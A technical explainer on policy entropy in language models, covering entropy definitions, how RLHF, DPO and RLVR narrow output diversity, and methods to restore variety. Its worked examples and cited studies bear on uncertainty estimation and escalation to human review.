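# Policy entropy as a safety signal in language models, from preference tuning to human escalation

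## What entropy measures in a language model

Policy entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the outputs it could produce. It is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation, and high when many continuations have similar probability. Developers plot entropy during training as a warning sign, because a steep fall often means that the model has stopped trying alternatives. In deployment, a system can compute entropy for a single question and, when it is high, decline to answer or pass the case to a person or a stronger model. Reviewers can also use entropy to find and check the answers, or the steps within an answer, where the model's probability was most divided.

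The last two uses assume that a model is more likely to be wrong when its entropy is high. But training on human preferences and reinforcement learning both tend to lower entropy, and a model can be wrong while its entropy is low. It is hard to tell whether low entropy still means a low risk of error after such training, partly because researchers use the word "entropy" for several different quantities.

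### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, such a rule for assigning probabilities is called a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the action can be either the next token or the complete response. Both readings are common, and they lead to different entropies.

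Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes it as a sum over the vocabulary, in essence

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rest have none. Their terms in the sum are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which makes 0.80 nats. A token with probability 1 would give zero, and three equally likely tokens would give 1.10, the maximum for three.

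Most samplers have a temperature setting $T$, which raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $T = 0.5$ the distribution above sharpens to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.35 nats. At $T = 2$ it flattens to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, with an entropy of 1.02. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so an entropy figure means little without the temperature used. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) samples answers at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty, then takes one more at 0.1 as the model's best attempt.

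Training logs record an average over many positions. The definition in Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right],$$

that is, token entropy averaged over each sampled response $y$ of length $|y|$, and then over responses and prompts. This is policy entropy in the strict sense. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, instead pool the tokens of all the responses to a prompt before dividing, which gives long responses more weight, so two logs with the same label need not agree exactly.

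Policy entropy values are small. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, policy entropy began at about 0.25 nats, roughly the entropy of a two-way choice at odds of 93 to 7. An average this low can still include a few highly uncertain positions among hundreds of near-certain ones. Low entropy can also have several explanations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, treats it as a warning of collapse and describes a healthy policy as peaked but with alternatives that still have a real chance of being sampled. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes that low token entropy may reflect confident reasoning, premature collapse or overfitting, depending on the stage of training and the domain.

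### Whole answers and their meanings

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer cares about the complete response. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and sequence entropy applies Shannon's formula to the distribution over complete responses:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log P(y \mid x), \qquad P(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

By the chain rule for entropy, sequence entropy equals the expected *sum* of the token entropies along a response, whereas policy entropy is their average. A model that averages 0.25 nats per token over responses of 400 tokens has a sequence entropy of about 100 nats. Sequence entropy therefore tends to increase with response length. Researchers often compensate by dividing each response's log-probability by its length. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that this correction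 had some empirical success but little theoretical justification. They also estimated sequence entropy from samples because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, which made an exact calculation infeasible.

A deeper trouble with sequence entropy is that it counts wording. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" are different sequences, and a model that wavers between them is not uncertain in any way that matters to the person asking. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy as the remedy. One groups the answers that share a meaning (a second model can judge which do), adds up the probabilities within each group $c$, and takes the entropy over groups:

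$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x).$$

In one published example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers, which mean the same thing, lowers it to 0.33 nats.

When a provider does not disclose probabilities, semantic entropy can be estimated by counting how many sampled answers share each meaning. Farquhar and colleagues found that this count-based version performs about as well as the one that uses probabilities. If ten sampled answers fall into meaning groups of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero, but token entropy may still be well above zero because the model had several likely ways to phrase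 the answer.

An answer can have zero semantic entropy and still be false, as when ten samples all repeat a popular misconception. A wrong answer given with low entropy is a confident error. Farquhar and colleagues built their method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed, and they state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Any method that measures only the spread of outputs has the same limit.

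### How training shapes the policy

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with more questions about Germany and Italy. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through several further stages, collectively called post-training.

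Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The model learns to imitate example responses using the same next-token objective as in pretraining, but the loss usually applies only to the response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports about 13,000 training prompts, with demonstrations by paid labelers, for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, whose recipe became the field's template. Later recipes use around a million examples, most of them synthetic.

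Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces imitation with judgment. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to give preferred responses higher scores. The developers then trained the language model to earn a high score $r(x,y)$ while charging it for drifting from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

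The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the policy and a frozen reference model assign to the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves diversity, preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers.

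Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of that same paper, reaches the RLHF objective by a shorter route. The objective has a known best solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation around, so that the policy itself implies a reward, and substituted that implied reward into the standard model of human preferences. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss to minimize is

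$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Training widens the gap between the two responses, measured relative to the reference model. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, keeping the RLHF objective and putting a verification function in place of the reward model. A widely used algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

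$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token gets its response's advantage, and the update makes tokens with positive advantage more likely. When all eight responses earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to this part of the update. The version of this method in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also limits the size of each update and keeps a KL penalty. Hao and colleagues drop the penalty, citing evidence that the model explores more broadly without it.

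Current training recipes combine these stages in many ways. In the November 2026 revision of his textbook, Lambert describes a newer pattern in which developers train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distill them into one. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had nine such specialists. The entropy of a released model therefore reflects the combined effect of many stages, and an outsider who measures it cannot easily attribute it to any one of them.

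### Scoring an uncertainty measure

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers more often ask whether wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones, because entropy is not itself a probability of being correct.

The usual statistic for ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For example, if three right answers have entropies of 0, 0.2 and 0.9 nats and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 1.1, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

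Selective prediction uses such a ranking to decide which cases to answer. The system answers when entropy is below a threshold and abstains otherwise, and coverage is the share of cases it answers. In the same example, answering every case gives an accuracy of 60%. A threshold of 1.0 nats lowers coverage to 80% and raises accuracy on the answered cases to 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 nats cuts coverage to 40% and raises accuracy to 100%.

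A model's confidence can be well calibrated without ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence on every question, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Doubling every entropy value doesn't affect the AUROC, but it can change which answers exceed a fixed threshold. So a finding that some training stage "harms uncertainty" is ambiguous until we know which of these properties got worse.

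### Missing knowledge and acceptable variety

A model may spread its probability across several outputs because it lacks the relevant knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the task allows several outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty). More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, where further data would not improve on a forecast of 50%. In language, aleatoric uncertainty often comes from the question. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, cite "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that several phrasings may be equally correct even when a question has one answer and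 the model has learned it.

There is a standard formula for separating the two, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses. In slightly fuller notation,

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(y \mid x, \theta)\right] + I(y; \theta \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the formula covers many settings of them that fit the training data. The first term, the average of the settings' entropies, is the aleatoric part. The second, the mutual information between parameters and output, is the epistemic part, and it is large when the settings give different predictions. A deployed language model has only one setting, so its entropy is a single $H(y \mid x, \theta)$. Under the formula, this would be wholly aleatoric, but in practice it mixes the two parts, because a model that has not learned a fact also tends to spread its probability over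 several guesses.

This mixture makes errors harder to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, and found that they predict errors better on unambiguous questions. When ambiguity was high, error rates were similar at low and high uncertainty. Semantic entropy also did not reliably identify ambiguous questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, a dataset in which many questions have several valid readings.

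A system's next step should depend on whether its uncertainty comes from ambiguity or missing knowledge. For an ambiguous question such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking the user what they meant, or abstaining. If knowledge is missing, the system should instead hedge, use a search tool or switch to a better model. A threshold on entropy alone cannot show which of these remedies is appropriate.

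## How preference tuning narrows a model's outputs

Preference tuning can lower a model's entropy on a question without adding any knowledge about it, because training moves probability toward the kind of response that raters favor, whether or not the alternatives were wrong. Robert Kirk and colleagues measured the effect in 2023. According to the account of their work in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), RLHF made summaries more alike, both among samples for one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference on instruction-following tasks. Researchers have since found narrowing in many other tasks, and they disagree about how much of it comes from the training objective, the raters or the fine-tuning data.

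### The best policy under a KL penalty

A short calculation gives the policy that maximizes the objective shared by RLHF and DPO. For a single prompt (so that $x$ can drop out of the notation), that objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ brings the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

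The terms in the denominator need not sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second part depends on the policy. Since a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, the best policy is $\pi^*$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw the consequence in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*: training of this kind steers the model toward a fixed target distribution, so one can ask beforehand whether the target itself is diverse.

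Often it is not. For any two responses the constant $Z$ cancels, leaving

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

A small $\beta$ turns a small reward gap into a large difference in probability, because the gap is divided by $\beta$ and then exponentiated. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as one that was equally likely before tuning.

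Suppose two answers are equally likely before tuning, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share preferring $y_1$ is $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, so a 60% share means a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model's odds are 1.5 to 1, and it gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The model then gives the first answer 98.3% of the time, and the entropy over the two answers falls from 0.69 nats before tuning to 0.09.

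In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the general rule for two outcomes. The tuned probability of an outcome $y$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. They say $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent on $p$ is usually between 10 and 100. The table applies the rule to answers that start out equally likely.

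| Raters who prefer the first answer | Model's share at $\beta = 1$ | At $\beta = 0.1$ | At $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

A model tuned this way has low entropy even on questions where its raters were almost evenly split, so treating low entropy as a sign of confidence can be misleading.

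Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this distortion remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They call its extreme form preference collapse. They also show that the tuned model inherits the reference model's bias. If the reference model had favored the second answer by 9 to 1 in the example above, the tuned model at $\beta = 1$ would give the first answer only 14% of the time, although most raters prefer it. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, which softens the effect, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the optimum itself is still biased.

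### Is the KL penalty the cause or the brake?

These papers disagree about which term reduces diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and treats the penalty as only opposing that effect. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer that the reference model could produce.

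All three positions are compatible with the formula for $\pi^*$. An answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ has not vanished in the sense of the proof, but nobody will ever sample it. Taking the penalty away entirely would make matters worse in theory, since an exact maximizer of reward alone outputs only top-scoring responses. So the reward term supplies the pressure, and a weak penalty lets most of it through. Slocum and colleagues have a narrower complaint, which survives this. The penalty splits into two parts,

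$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),$$

an entropy bonus and a reward for staying close to what the reference model would write. One coefficient controls both. A developer who lowers $\beta$ so that the model can move away from its starting point also gives up the entropy bonus, perhaps without meaning to.

When two answers earn equal rewards, the second term of the log-ratio is zero, and they keep the odds they had in the reference model at any $\beta$. An unusual but correct answer therefore doesn't become more likely relative to a familiar one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the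 untuned model already favored. The formula would have preserved the starting odds, so unless those were very lopsided, the training process must have narrowed the model further than its target required.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

The objective alone doesn't explain why models converge on the *same* stock phrases and jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this to the preference data. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and the paper's hypothesis is that raters therefore favor typical responses even when these are no better. It models the reward as

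$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \epsilon,$$

where a pretrained model's log-probability stands in for typicality, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the reference distribution as a temperature below 1 would. For example, if two equally good jokes start with odds of 3 to 1, those odds stay the same without the bias. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2 and the odds become 9 to 1. Typicality has the most influence when many responses are about equally good, as in creative writing.

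To measure the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but the more typical one still tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 when GLM 4.5 did. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but its size is less certain, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The 0.57 estimate also can't be put directly into the formula for $\gamma$, because it is based on the average log-probability per token and the formula needs the log-probability of the whole response.

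### Fine-tuning data and the Olmo 3 checkpoints

A model's outputs can also narrow during supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning begins. If the example responses used in fine-tuning resemble one another, the model's own responses will too. The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with the weights and data from every stage of post-training, so outsiders can measure each stage separately. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, April 2026) does this by comparing 13 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values.

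Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.6. Their main measure was the average distance between pairs of responses, computed from sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers. They removed the reasoning traces before measuring this, so their figures describe only the final answers.

The checkpoints are the base model and models from three lines of training that start from it, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their fine-tuning used about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The six RL-Zero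 models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line of training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity loss in the Think line came from supervised fine-tuning, which has neither a reward nor a KL penalty, so the formula for $\pi^*$ cannot explain it. This left little for DPO to remove. In the Instruct line, DPO removed a further 23% of base diversity, as one would expect from its objective. DPO can evidently remove a lot of diversity or almost none, depending on the model it starts from. Both lines ended at about the same level of diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the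 data affect when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how far.

That conclusion is tentative because the study compares existing models instead of varying only the data. The Instruct line is especially hard to interpret. It began fine-tuning from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, which may reflect its broader data or simply the effects of retraining. RL-Zero's diversity also came with much weaker performance. Its variants correctly answered 50% to 61% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for Instruct.

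How much the outputs appear to narrow also depends on the measure. The average Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different responses the 16 samples contain, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final ones. In the Think line's creative writing, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think models' answers on contested values also grew more alike on the embedding measure, but a classifier that checks whether one text contradicts another still found contradictions among them. Semantic entropy often relies on such a classifier, so it may not fall when an embedding measure of diversity does.

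Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether step-by-step reasoning was making the answers similar. They made the Think models skip it by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of each response. Accuracy dropped by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Diversity was unchanged at every stage of training, apart from slight increases on story writing and one instruction-following test, so the narrowing was in the weights rather than the response format.

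### Narrowing that removes errors

Developers want some loss of diversity. Suppose a base model answers an arithmetic question ten times, giving the right answer six times and a different wrong answer each of the other four times. Its semantic entropy is 1.23 nats. If the tuned model is right all ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, at no loss to the user.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether training narrowed a model's outputs or just removed its errors. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity once over all responses and once over the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, diversity among correct responses would have stayed the same. The share of the drop that persisted among correct responses varied widely by task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions, and between 57% and 64% for mathematics. On the programming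 sets, it was 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The programming figures may understate the narrowing, because embeddings can miss differences in how programs work. In a separate comparison of program structure, the Think model's correct HumanEval solutions were quite similar to one another.

Even real narrowing can be beneficial. Judges preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, although the stories had become formulaic. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Overweighting the majority then helps cancel out individual mistakes, as a vote would, but it is harder to defend where the minority held a genuinely different view.

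Narrower outputs reduce the benefit of sampling a model repeatedly. Majority voting, which returns the most common of several answers, raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24% but the Think model's by only 0.4%, since 16 nearly identical answers carry little more information than one. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. The most common answer was often the misconception, and concentrating probability on it produces a confident error.

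Preference tuning also has a drawback on questions where reasonable people differ. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, separate a model's default view from its ability to take another view on request. A default is harmless as long as the user can override it. To test whether users still can after training, they trained three models on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, with a separate run toward each side. In the supervised runs, the models learned early in the first pass through the data to choose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposite side when instructed to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it.

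DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty made them worse. These runs used deliberately one-sided data, so they show what the methods can do with such data, not how much they have affected any released model. Further training on identifying viewpoints restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly in place.

### Models that vary too much

Whether a model is too narrow depends on how varied it should be. Skobelev and colleagues, writing in September 2026, use the people the model is meant to resemble as the standard. They divide the model's collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide, by that of those people. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates excess variety. In the earlier example, two raters drawn at random agree 52% of the time and two samples from the model tuned at $\beta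 = 0.1$ agree 97% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.9.

The researchers tested four small open models, two Gemma and two Qwen, first on three large opinion surveys. Before any further training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was closest to 1. The researchers then compared the models' code with solutions by human programmers. Because complete programs almost never match exactly, they scored structural similarity instead of counting exact matches. The two Gemma models varied too little and the two Qwen models too much, with median ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64. However, the human solutions had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the extra variety may consist of wrong programs.

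Further fine-tuning on human responses moved the models toward the human level of diversity, whether they started above or below it. On the surveys, every combination of model and survey came within 10% of the right ratio after roughly 3,000 examples. Training on fewer examples could make the ratio worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 before falling again. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the human and model collision probabilities cannot exceed $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$, where $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's. A model that learns the human distribution well enough must therefore get its diversity about right. So supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's outputs. It probably did so in the Think line because the examples came from two similar teachers.

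### Training and prompting for variety

If one coefficient does two jobs, an obvious remedy is to use two. Soft preference learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy bonus its own weight $\alpha$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)].$$

The optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ recovers the ordinary objective. In the running example with $\beta = 0.1$, raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers the first answer's share from 98.3% to 88.4% and raises the entropy from 0.09 to 0.36 nats. Setting $\alpha = 1$ restores the raters' 60%. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole responses, so it preserves their order of likelihood. Ordinary temperature works token by token and can produce nonsense. In one demonstration,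 a DPO model's output at temperature 1.4 degenerated into fragments of code.

Slocum and colleagues found that soft preference learning gave Mistral-7B a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with temperature scaling on all nine combinations of measures they tried. It helped most on hard problems with many attempts, solving 10% more of the hardest GSM8K questions than standard DPO when given 128 tries. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium questions, and full proportional representation at $\alpha = 1$ lowered quality too much to be practical. Xiao and colleagues go further and drop the reference model from the penalty, leaving only the entropy bonus with a weight of 1, so that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences exactly. A practical version brought Llama-2-7B about 29% closer to those preferences than standard RLHF did. H-DPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, also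 gives the entropy term an adjustable weight, though mainly to make the policy sharper.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards rather than the penalty. They raise the reward for good but improbable responses just enough to make all good responses equally likely at the optimum. In a chat experiment, a model trained this way produced a larger number of distinct responses than the base model, but they were about as similar in meaning as those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

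*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, DivPO, that also changes which responses the model learns from. It samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. Ordinary practice pairs the best response with the worst. DivPO instead prefers the rarest of the high-scoring responses and rejects the most common of the low-scoring ones, then applies the usual DPO loss. Rarity can be measured by a response's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by another model's judgment. When asked for random characters, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than 10% of them Astrid. The characters generated after DivPO training were up to 45.6% more varied than those generated after DPO, at similar or better quality.

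Verbalized sampling needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user might ask for five, together with their probabilities. The idea is that even if the model gives its most typical response, the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set rather than one particular joke. Average diversity scores across the models tested rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. This counts against the broader claim by Karouzos and colleagues that no change at inference alone can address the collapse. Their experiment removed the reasoning trace but did not test asking for several answers at once.

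Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. A plain request for five jokes already scored 58.8. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports an independent test on simple questions with many valid answers. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of them, and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, so a system that estimates entropy by asking the original question several times will still measure the narrow distribution.

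## Why reinforcement learning drives entropy down

Under a KL penalty, preference tuning has a fixed target, and one can work out beforehand how narrow it is. Much RLVR training drops the penalty, and the reward alone does nothing to preserve variety, since a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives varied correct answers. Entropy is then free to fall, and it often does so within the first few hundred updates. It falls this fast because an update lowers entropy when the tokens the model already favors are also the ones that earn reward, as they usually are in a well-pretrained model.

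### The effect of one update on entropy

At each position, a language model computes a score $z_a$, called a logit, for every token $a$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

A training step changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average. Differentiating the softmax gives, to first order,

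$$\Delta \log \pi_a \approx \Delta z_a - \sum_b \pi_b\,\Delta z_b.$$

Entropy is $H = -\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$, and its change is $-\sum_a \Delta\pi_a \log \pi_a - \sum_a \Delta\pi_a$. The last sum is zero, since whatever probability some tokens gain the others lose. Replacing $\Delta\pi_a$ with $\pi_a\,\Delta\log\pi_a$ leaves

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a \log\pi_a\Big(\Delta z_a - \sum_b \pi_b\,\Delta z_b\Big) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log \pi_a,\; \Delta z_a\right).$$

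*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this result, adapting a proof by Jiacai Liu. When the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

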